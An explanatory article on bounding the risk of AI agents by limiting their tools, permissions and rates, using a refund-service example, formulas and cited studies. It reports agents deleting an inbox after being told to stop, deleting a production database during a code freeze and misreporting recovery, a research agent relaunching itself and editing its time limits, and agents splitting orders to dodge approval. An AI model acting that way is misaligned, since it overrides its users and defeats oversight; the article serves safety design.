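# Bounding the risk of AI agent systems by limiting what they may do

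## What does bounding risk by limiting actions mean?

Bounding the risk of AI agents by limiting their actions is an approach to AI safety and computer security. The people who deploy an agent restrict beforehand what it is technically able to do, so that the worst result is tolerable even if the agent behaves unexpectedly. For example, a company might cap how much money an agent can pay out in a day, or give it read-only access to a database. The more familiar way to make an AI system safe is to train the model to behave well and then test whether it does. Limiting actions doesn't require predicting how the model will behave, but it does depend on the software around the model and the judgement of whoever set the limits.

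### Agents, tools and a refund service

An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the results. A *tool* is a function that lets the agent read or change something outside the model. A language model can draft an email or recommend a share on its own, but it needs tools to send the email or buy the share.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and sorted them by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein inferred use from download counts and could not observe whether agents then called the tools, so the percentages are a proxy, though a shift that large is hard to attribute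 to the method alone.

A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's knowledge or actions. Some of these systems have an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. *Delegation* is when one agent hands another a task, and possibly some of its own permissions.

Suppose a retailer runs a refund service with three agents. The mail agent reads customer mail and passes on a summary of each request. The records agent reads customer records to see what the customer bought and whether the retailer has already refunded it. The payment agent pays refunds and sends replies. The work follows a fixed order, so the service doesn't need an orchestrator. A larger customer service department, where a complaint might require a refund, a repair or a lawyer, would probably need one.

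The three agents have very different powers, which can be compared in terms of *capability minimization*, the practice of showing an agent as few risky tools as possible. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates every tool as low, medium or high risk. Read-only tools are low risk. Tools that send, delete, share, pay or update are medium or high risk, and an agent sees these only after certain facts are recorded, which in the refund service might include a confirmed order number. On this scale, the mail agent and the records agent have only low-risk tools, and the payment agent has all the riskier ones. However, the scale rates each tool separately, so it does not account for the payment agent acting on what the other two pass to it.

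### The action surface and its neighbours

The *action surface* is everything an agent or system is technically able to do through its tools, permissions and links to other agents. Stein and several others call it the action space. A *permission* lets an agent use a given tool on a given resource under stated conditions. For example, a permission might let the payment agent pay up to $100 to the card that the customer used for the order.

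Working out an agent's action surface takes more than reading its list of tools. Stein points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, but also through a browser tool if it has the login details, or through a code execution tool if it has the access tokens. Removing the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To establish whether a user named O'Hara can get at file X, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Similarly, an agent that can edit its own permissions has a much larger action surface than its current permissions suggest.

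Three other properties of an agent are easy to confuse with its action surface.

*Autonomy* is how far an agent decides its own steps without human approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, also separates autonomy from the action surface. Stein traces autonomy to the way people configure a system. Siri and Alexa ask the user at most steps, while the coding agent Claude Code can carry out many steps from a single prompt. Requiring human approval reduces autonomy, and it also shrinks the action surface if software enforces the requirement. If the retailer only instructs the payment agent to ask a clerk before paying, the agent has less autonomy but can still technically pay without asking. If the payment software blocks every payment until the clerk approves it, approval becomes a condition on the agent's permission,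 so the action surface shrinks too.

Capability is what the underlying model could accomplish if it had the means. Giving the mail agent a much stronger model would change how well it reads and reasons, but would not give it any new tools. According to Stein, the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. This is roughly right for a fixed set of tools, though a stronger model may find uses for them that their designers missed.

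The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The refund service's inbox is one such point because anyone can write to it. A fraudster could try *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

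Stein argues that the action space defines the attack surface, because tools that open the web expose an agent to more hostile text and because a hijacked agent can only do what its tools allow. Both observations are correct, but the two terms mean different things. If the retailer accepted mail only from verified customers, the attack surface would shrink, but the payment agent could still pay out as much as before. A cap on payments would limit how much the agent could pay out without shrinking the attack surface. The cap would also limit losses when there is no attacker and the agent has simply misread an invoice.

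### A bound on probability and a bound on severity

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Bounded risk* is risk with a stated upper limit on the loss, its probability, or both. The two limits require different kinds of evidence.

Limiting actions can bound the severity of a mistake. Suppose the retailer's payment software refuses any refund above $100 and stops after 50 refunds a day. The service can then pay out at most 50 × $100 = $5,000 in a day, regardless of what the mail agent read or what the payment agent chose. A hard cap of this kind is a *budget*. We can calculate it without knowing how likely a mistake is, but it holds only if the software counts every payment and there is no other way to move money.

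A bound on probability usually comes from testing. Suppose the retailer sends 3,000 test emails through the service and finds no wrong refunds. If the true chance of a wrong refund per email were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.001. The retailer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one email in a thousand leads to a wrong refund. The claim holds only for emails that resemble the test emails, and a fraudster will deliberately write ones that don't. It also doesn't limit the size of a wrong refund, which could be $20 or, without a cap, $200,000.

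The two bounds combine in a simple inequality. If *L* is the day's loss and it can never exceed *B*, then the expected loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le P(L>0)\cdot B.$$

If a loss has a 10% chance of happening and is capped at $5,000, the expected loss is at most $500. If the retailer doesn't know the probability, it can assume the worst case, a probability of 1, and the expected loss is still at most $5,000. Without a cap, the expected loss has no upper limit, even if the probability is small. This is the main appeal of limiting severity when behaviour is hard to predict.

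A bound covers only the kind of loss it was set for, though. The $5,000 bound applies to refunds, but the payment agent also sends replies. A single reply could disclose another customer's address or promise compensation that the retailer then has to honour. Capping the number of replies would do little to bound this risk, because the harm from one email has no obvious maximum. The retailer would instead need to limit who can receive a reply or what the agent can put in it.

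### The argument in four premises

The case for limiting actions runs as follows.

1. The more tools, steps and fellow agents an agent has, the more different things it could do.
2. Testing reaches only part of that range, and a good test result does not rule out harm in the rest.
3. An agent can cause harm outside the model only through actions that its tools, permissions and links make possible.
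4. Limits on those actions, so long as enforcement holds, therefore limit the harm too, whichever action the agent takes and for whatever reason.

It follows that people can bound the harm an agent does without predicting its behaviour. This bound depends on premises 3 and 4. The first two premises explain why people would want it. If they were false, a cap on refunds would still work, but the retailer could reasonably rely on its tests instead.

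The second premise has good support. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues observed that agents often need long sequences of correct actions, so rare errors in single steps can add up to likely failure. Testing each subtask separately helps. One company building an agent to troubleshoot cloud services wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculation and reasoning. But these tests don't show whether the agent will chain the subtasks reliably, and real deployments contain many rare situations that nobody thought to test. Shavit and colleagues found few better solutions than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to the real ones. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva add that such an agent can give different outputs for the same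 input, and that agents that behave well alone may behave badly when they interact at scale.

Premise 3 is almost true by definition for databases and bank accounts. Stein cites production agents that deleted live databases and exposed patient records, and attributes the damage to their having tools for irreversible actions. The premise is harder to defend for speech, because an agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, as Stein notes, and the user can then act on the deception. If the mail agent writes a summary that persuades a clerk to pay $10,000 by hand, the payment is made with the clerk's permissions and doesn't count against the agent's budget. The premise holds only if messages to people count as actions, and even then a limit on the agent does not bound what a persuaded person may do.

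How much premise 4 guarantees becomes clearer in a formal version. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines an *admissible action set*:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adm}} = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A} : \mathrm{Feasible}(a) = 1 \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Risk}(a) \le \rho_{\max} \,\}$$

Here 𝒜 contains every action the agent could propose. Feasible equals 1 when an action passes all the hard policy rules in the current situation, Risk is the action's score, and ρ_max is the highest score the policy allows. Software fixes the set, and the model can pick the most useful action in it. By definition, the set excludes every action that breaks the policy, so the proof takes one line and the guarantee is only as good as the rules and scores that people supply. If a refund policy had no rule about who receives the money, it would allow a $90 payment to a thief, and the proof would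 still be valid.

Limits require foresight about kinds of harm, but not about every way each harm could arise. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a version of the objection that limits need as much foresight as tests. They noted that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving a system meets it would require showing that every possible threat had been anticipated. The objection is partly right, because someone has to think of overpayment before anyone writes a cap on refunds. But that person does not have to think of the misread decimal point or the instruction hidden in a complaint, because the cap applies to both. There are fewer kinds of harm than ways of causing them, and a retailer may already know the kinds from its human staff.

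### From least privilege to agents

The oldest part of the approach dates from when many people first began to share one computer. Saltzer and Schroeder open with the example of an airline. A reservation clerk is allowed to book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list. The airline might want to withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

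When "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" was written, attempts to break into a large number of general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws. The paper therefore offers eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. One is *least privilege*: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". According to the paper, the main benefit is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit after a misuse.

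Two more principles from the same list explain how a computer can apply the rule. Under *fail-safe defaults*, the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. For agents, the *enforcement point*, which is software outside the model, checks each proposed action and permits, refuses or escalates it. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason for careful review.

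Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. A programmer in 1975 could read a program to find out which privileges its job required, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so whoever sets its permissions has to guess some of the privileges it will need.

Shavit and colleagues applied the idea to language-model agents in 2023, when, by their account, GPT-4 could still complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. In their section on constraining the action space, they recommend requiring a user's approval for any decision too important to delegate, such as a large and irreversible financial transaction, and barring agents from some actions altogether, such as controlling weapons. They also suggest that agents "time out" periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them, in case one runs unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. The model's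 developer, the company that deploys the agent or the user could impose these limits.

The same section describes the difficulties. A person who approves an action needs enough context to understand it, and someone with many requests to approve will give each little thought. Every restriction also makes the agent somewhat less useful. Shavit and colleagues expected hard-coded restrictions to become less effective as agents improved, because an agent that may send email could convince a human to take an action that the agent itself may not. They proposed confining agents to monitored channels and running them in *sandboxes*, isolated environments from which a program should not be able to reach anything else. But they doubted that the sandboxes of the day would hold highly capable agents, and they left open the question of how to test a sandbox against such an agent without risking its escape.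 They also acknowledged that none of their practices covered attackers who hijack an agent, so the practices do not address prompt injection.

Developers have since adopted several of these measures, though unevenly. Of the 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risk in agent products, eight limited which tools their agents could use or how, and seven had users confirm, approve or revise what the agent did. Fifteen introduced predetermined actions or responses, or constraints on output, to make behaviour more predictable. The sample is too small to show how common these practices are across the industry. Some of the developers also designed their agents' actions to be reversible, which bounds the severity of mistakes. For example, a mistaken refund costs a retailer little if it can be recalled within a day and somebody notices the mistake in time.

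## Does the room for unexpected behaviour grow with scale?

The argument's first two premises are that a system can behave in more ways when it has more tools, steps and fellow agents, and that testing covers only some of those ways. Simple arithmetic supports the first premise. The second also holds, though not only because there are so many possible behaviours. Neither premise shows that larger systems fail more often, and in some experiments they failed less often.

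### Counting the possibilities

Suppose an agent can choose among *k* actions at each step and takes *T* steps. It has *k* choices at the first step, *k* at the second and so on, which gives *k*^*T* possible sequences. With ten actions and five steps, that is 10^5, or 100,000. If *n* agents act side by side, each step has *k*^*n* possible combinations, and the whole run has

$$(k^{n})^{T} = k^{nT}$$

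possible sequences. Three agents with ten actions each over five steps have 10^15 of them. A tester who ran a million sequences every second would need about 32 years to get through them all.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with both the number of steps and the number of agents. Adding a sixth step for the three agents multiplies it by 1,000, and adding a fourth agent multiplies it by 100,000. Doubling each agent's actions from ten to twenty multiplies it by 2^15, or 32,768. Halving the actions divides it by the same number, so removing a few tools can eliminate most of the possible sequences.

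The number of possible links between agents grows more slowly. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so three agents have 3, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. A mistake or a planted instruction can spread through any link, and a link may also let one agent use another's permissions. But designers choose how many links to open. If ten agents can talk only to an orchestrator, the system has ten links instead of the 55 possible among all eleven agents.

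In some ways the formula understates the range. A tool almost always allows more than one action. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's action space as every tool combined with every valid setting of its parameters. A refund tool that accepts any amount from one cent to $100 therefore offers 10,000 actions for each possible recipient. Systems with more agents also tend to take more steps. In the paper's experiments, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, and the curve fitted to larger systems gives about 157 turns for ten agents, though many of those turns would be messages rather than actions through tools.

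In other ways the formula overstates the room for unexpected behaviour. Many sequences have the same effect, such as those that differ only in which order the records agent looks up first. Many more are harmless. The formula also counts every sequence equally, although an agent is more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one of the ten actions is harmful. Of the 100,000 five-step sequences, 9^5 = 59,049 avoid it, so 41% include it. With three agents, the share rises to 79%. Agents that never choose the harmful action have a failure rate of zero in both cases, so these percentages are not probabilities of failure.

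Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when agents work together, and that the space of potential failures expands exponentially as organisations grant more autonomy. The formula supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if "potential" means "possible". It does not show how many of those failures will happen.

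### What a clean test record can show

The retailer's 3,000 clean tests were one case of a general rule. For *N* independent tests without a failure, the same calculation gives this 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p*:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. Suppose a company runs the refund service for many retailers and its agent handles a million tasks a day. The test record is then consistent with anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure. If its traffic grew tenfold, it would need thirty million to keep the same bound.

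This rule does not depend on the number of possible sequences. Ten thousand tests cover at most one in 100 billion of the three agents' 10^15 sequences, yet they give the same bound as they would for a system with only a few hundred. Opinion polls work for the same reason: a random sample of a thousand voters is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. Testing can therefore bound the risk even when the range of possible behaviour is huge, provided the tests are a fair sample of the work the system will actually do. Such a sample becomes harder to arrange as systems grow.

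Attackers are one reason the number of possible inputs matters. A message that would arrive by chance once in a trillion tasks can arrive every day after a fraudster discovers that it works. A larger number of possible inputs gives the fraudster more messages to try and makes testers more likely to miss one that works.

Another reason is that the system keeps changing. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and recommend retesting any agent after an update. Agents also adapt to one another, so cooperation that was stable in testing can break down later. Strictly, each new tool, link or model starts a new test record with *N* at zero.

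The tests may also be less independent than they look. If the company produced its 10,000 test emails by changing the names and amounts in 100 templates, the emails may count as little more than 100 independent tests. The bound would then be 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. Missed failures also raise the bound. If whoever checks the results catches only half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles to about 6/*N*.

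Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulations to sandboxes to small pilots, and moving on only when the evidence from one stage is good enough. A pilot with real customers is a much fairer sample than a simulation. But the rule of three still applies, and a pilot kept small for safety will be too small to reveal rare failures.

### More possibilities without more failures

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step fails with probability *q* and nobody corrects the failures, the chance of at least one failure in *T* steps is

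$$1 - (1-q)^{T}.$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, a task of 50 steps has a 39% chance of containing a failure. A better model that fails on 0.1% of steps would bring this down to 5%, although the number of possible sequences would be the same. If the company then gave the better model tasks of 500 steps, the chance would return to 39%. With ten possible actions per step, the number of sequences would have risen from 10^50 to 10^500, while the chance of failure per task would be the same as at the start.

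The number of possible behaviours can change without the rate of actual failures changing with it. Whether larger systems fail more often depends on whether models and checks improve faster than tasks grow. A verifier that catches and corrects nine in ten failed steps lowers the failure rate as much as making the model ten times more reliable. Counting possible behaviours can't show whether larger systems fail more often, so answering that question requires experiments that vary the tools, the length of the task or the number of agents.

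### More tools

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use broader tools than a task needs. They wrote 544 simulated tasks and supplied each with three low-privilege tools and three with higher privileges, such as administrator access or the power to skip an approval. Two language models and then two human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone. The low-privilege tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

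Of eleven models given the same tools, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were over-privileged in fewer than 10% of cases, while Qwen3-8B was in 64.9%. The number of possible choices was the same for all, so it can't explain the difference. Model size explains only part of it. Qwen3.5-397B, with about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, was still over-privileged in more than a quarter of cases in every field that Yang and colleagues tested, from healthcare to cloud infrastructure.

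Most of GPT-5.2's failures appeared only after temporary faults. It started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 cases, but moved to one in 13 cases after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 cases after trying two. A test in which the tools always worked would have found 5 of these 53 failures. A test can therefore be large and clean and still not resemble real work, where connections do drop.

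Training can lower the rate of over-privileged choices, but it has to target that behaviour. AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests, cut the harmfulness score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. When Yang and colleagues instead trained models to prefer the narrowest sufficient tool, Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools also helped, but less once those tools had begun to fail.

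Better models and better training lowered the rate of overreach without removing any tools, which counts against the idea that more options must mean more failures. But Qwen3-8B still overreached in more than a quarter of cases after training, and removing the three high-privilege tools would have reduced that to zero without making any task impossible. In real deployments, though, nobody can be sure in advance that the narrow tools will be enough. An over-privileged choice is also not harmful in itself, since an agent that uses administrator access to read a calendar may do nothing else with that access.

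### Longer tasks

Longer tasks seem to make an agent's failures less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated two kinds of error. Suppose the retailer gives an agent the same complaint 30 times. If the agent refunds $20 too much every time, the error is *bias*. If it sometimes refunds too much, sometimes too little and sometimes nothing at all, the error is mostly *variance*. The two add up to the total:

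$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Incoherence ranges from 0, where a model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, where its mistakes follow no pattern.

Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and attitudes relevant to safety. On questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning or actions than the median were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

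Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as failures become less frequent. Suppose a model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and its successor has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, although variance and the remaining error have both fallen. Similarly, the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but they were less coherent on the hardest questions. That trend was noisier than the one on easy questions, where the larger models were more coherent.

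*The Hot Mess of AI* therefore supports a narrower claim, that the remaining failures on long and difficult tasks are hard to anticipate. A tester who sees an agent handle a complaint correctly once learns less about the next attempt than she might think, and correcting one mistake won't prevent a different one.

The finding is based on models that all date from the first half of 2025 and on tasks that mostly had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues expect that consistent errors could dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong goal. An agent's failures would then be easier to predict but could be more damaging, because they would all push towards that goal.

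### More agents

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system. In an *independent* system, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* system, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* system, agents debate with each other, and a *hybrid* system has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The experiment covered 260 configurations of nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, office work and planning in Minecraft. Each system had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

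| System | Extra work from coordination failures (single agent = 1) | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues describe the figure of 17.2 as error amplification. It is an estimate, based on the text that the agents produced while working, of how much additional work their failures to coordinate caused. It does not mean that independent agents failed at 17 times as many tasks. By the paper's task-level measure, multi-agent systems failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the average completion rates in the table suggest an even smaller difference for every design except the independent one. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the systems,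 the amplification figure no longer had a statistically significant effect on performance.

Performance depended much more on the kind of task than on the presence of extra agents. Averaged over all tasks and designs, adding agents lowered performance by 0.3%. Centralised systems scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents scored 70.0% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and both jobs were unnecessary.

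Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% where agents or an orchestrator reviewed the work, but rose by 4.6% among independent agents. Centralised systems left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. But the reviews used up part of a fixed budget, and the extra agents introduced failures that a single agent can't have, such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who does what. Such failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised systems and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

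This is the best controlled evidence on the question so far, and it doesn't show that failures multiply with the number of agents. It also measures unfinished tasks, which are a poor guide to harm, since a team can fail to craft a wall without harming anyone or delete something while completing its task. Most of the systems were small. Cost may keep many real systems small too, since *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that text use per agent was lowest at around eight agents.

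Reid and colleagues describe how failures could spread in larger organisations. They identify six types of failure in systems where one organisation controls all the agents, and illustrate each with an invented case. In their example of *cascading* failure, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K. A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books the trucks, each assuming the previous agent's output is correct. The refund service could fail in the same way. The payment software would reject a $10.50 claim that the mail agent misread as $105, but it would pay a $9.50 claim misread as $95.

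In one case, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A communications agent misreads this and tells the public that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. The next two cases involve no misreading. In one, an agent orders stock for an expected rush while another raises the price by 250%, which ends the rush. In the other, two purchasing agents have conflicting targets, and one starts splitting its orders into $9,999 pieces because anything above $10,000 needs approval. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that data on real failures of this kind are scarce. Their cases show that agents can fail together even when each passes its own tests, but not how often this happens.

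### Why copies of one model fail together

The last two of the six types, which Reid and colleagues call *monoculture collapse* and *conformity bias*, undermine redundancy, a common engineering safeguard against random failures. Suppose three agents check each refund for fraud, and each misses 5% of frauds. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fraud with probability 0.05^3 = 0.000125, or one time in 8,000. If they always miss the same frauds, the probability is 5%, and the second and third agents add no protection.

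Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose 1% of frauds deceive every copy of the model, and each copy misses another 4% at random. The chance that all three miss a fraud is then about

$$0.01 + 0.04^3 \approx 0.0101.$$

That is roughly 80 times the figure for independent agents, even though each agent is as accurate as before. Adding a hundred more copies could not bring it below 1%.

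Copies of one model share weaknesses because they share the same training. A phrase that one copy misinterprets is likely to mislead the others, even if their instructions give them different job titles. Reid and colleagues give the example of five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from the same model, that miss a new scheme because of its wording. The system reports high confidence because all five agree. Models from different companies are only partly independent, since they often have similar designs and learned from overlapping web text. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable.

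Copies don't fail in exactly the same way, because a language model generates its words partly at random. Hägele and colleagues measured how much this helps by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. In the fraud example, more copies would likewise reduce the random 4% but not the shared 1%. Averaging is also hard to apply to actions, as Hägele and colleagues point out, because actions usually can't be undone. The payment agent can't send ten replies and average the results, though it can draft ten and choose the most typical.

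Conformity bias can make things worse by spreading one agent's mistake to others. Language models tend to agree with what they read, so agents that would have answered correctly alone may repeat a confident early error. Each agent that agrees makes the rest more likely to do the same. The retailer could reduce this risk by having its three fraud checkers answer before they see each other's verdicts. It could also use different models, though this may reduce performance. In 13 trials of mixed teams on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while debating teams scored 2 points higher.

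Shared weaknesses also affect the timing of failures. If 10,000 copies of an agent each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, one copy fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, a day with more than five of them is very rare. If one trigger affects every copy, there may be no failures for 27 years, and then all 10,000 copies fail on the same day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a bound on it doesn't show whether losses will be small and steady or come as a single very large one.

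### Mishaps within granted permissions

Several real mishaps happened without an attacker or a broken limit. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes one in which a security researcher at Meta asked an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to handle her email inbox. The agent began deleting messages and carried on after she told it to stop. It was able to delete mail, and her instruction to stop was only more text for it to read, because nothing outside the model enforced it.

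The software company Replit's coding agent caused a larger loss in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. By his public account, he had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. The agent still deleted the application's live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

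The AI Scientist, a research agent from 2024, misbehaved in less obvious ways. Its developers let it write and run code with little isolation from the rest of the computer. According to their account, which Reid and colleagues quote, the agent once wrote code that relaunched itself, and the copies multiplied until a person stopped them. In another run, it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It could try this because the limit was in code it was allowed to change.

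United Nations University describes how an agent might reach such a point through steps that each seem reasonable given the one before. An agent can't find an old email, so it writes a script to search more thoroughly. The script fails because a component is missing, and installing it causes a conflict with another program. Without asking the user, the agent eventually decides to reinstall the whole system, a step very far from what the user wanted.

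In these cases the limits were missing or consisted only of instructions, unlike cases in which agents break out of a test environment. They can't show how often agents fail, since nobody has counted the inboxes and databases that agents handled without trouble, but they do show that the harmful act can be ordinary. A tester might never have guessed that an agent would empty an inbox after being told to stop, or delete a database during a freeze, but anyone listing what the two agents were able to do would have put deletion near the top.

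## How can limits bound harm that nobody predicted?

A cap on how many messages the agent could delete before a person checked would have protected the inbox, even if nobody foresaw that the agent would ignore the word "stop". Whoever set the cap would have needed to know only that the agent could delete mail. The same reasoning works for any action an agent can take, and simple arithmetic turns the caps into an upper limit on the total loss.

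### The inequality

Suppose an agent has a fixed list of possible actions. For each action *a*, let *h*(*a*) be the most that performing it once can cost, and let *r*(*a*) be the number of times the enforcement point permits it in a period, such as an hour. If the agent performs the action *N*(*a*) times, this costs at most *N*(*a*)·*h*(*a*). The enforcement point refuses further attempts once the count reaches *r*(*a*), so *N*(*a*) can't exceed *r*(*a*). Adding up all the actions gives a limit on the period's total loss *L*:

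$$L \le \sum_a N(a)\,h(a) \le \sum_a r(a)\,h(a).$$

The agent's decisions affect only *N*(*a*), which does not appear in the final sum. Suppose an agent can issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $500 each and 50 vouchers an hour of up to $20 each. The company can lose at most 20 × $500 + 50 × $20 = $11,000 an hour, whether the agent misreads an invoice, obeys a fraudster or fails in some way that nobody has thought of.

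The order of the actions doesn't matter either, so the bound avoids the exponential growth in possible sequences of actions. For an agent with ten possible actions, the sum has ten terms whether the agent takes five steps or fifty.

A version of this inequality comes from insurance. In the framework of Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, software outside the model puts a price on each action before it happens and reserves that amount from a budget. If too little is left, the software substitutes a safer action or asks a person. The price of action *s* doesn't have to be its worst possible cost. It only has to cover the loss with probability at least 1 − *α_s*. The chance that at least one price turns out too low is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so if the *α_s* add up to at most *α*, then

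$$P(\text{total loss never exceeds total reserved}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

A probabilistic bound on an action's harm helps when that harm has no obvious maximum, but the bound has to be very reliable. For a run of 1,000 actions and an overall failure probability *α* of 5%, each bound must hold with probability 99.995%. By the rule of three, confirming that from testing alone would take about 60,000 trials without a failure. A hard cap on the action needs far less evidence, so it is the better choice where possible.

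Chen also let three models propose changes to a live database through this software. At a low budget, none of them caused a loss, although they differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal. This result is less impressive because the software also releases little of the agents' useful work at low budgets. The reserve required to release half of the agents' authority varied by a factor of 22 across four test environments.

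### Size, speed and time to stop

Limits of one $10,000 refund an hour and 20 $500 refunds an hour allow the same total loss, but the second gives people a better chance to intervene. A single large refund can lose the full amount before anyone notices, while someone may spot the third or fourth small refund and stop the rest. IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends limiting the size and speed of an agent's changes separately, because size limits contain the impact and speed limits give people time to notice a problem.

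If an agent can perform *λ* actions an hour, each costing at most *h*, and someone stops it after *D* hours, the loss is at most

$$L \le \lambda\, h\, D.$$

A faulty refund agent that runs for three hours can therefore lose $30,000. But the formula assumes an even pace, which a cap of 20 refunds an hour doesn't guarantee. The agent could pay all 20 in the first minute, and stopping it after six minutes would then save nothing. If the software resets its count on the hour, the agent could pay 20 refunds at 10:59 and 20 more at 11:00, losing $20,000 in two minutes. Requiring a gap of three minutes between refunds would solve both problems. The agent could then pay at most three refunds, or $1,500, in six minutes.

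Reversibility reduces the loss further. Suppose the company can recall any refund for *W* hours after paying it. When someone stops the agent, only refunds older than that are permanent, so

$$L_{\text{permanent}} \le \lambda\, h \cdot \max(0,\, D-W).$$

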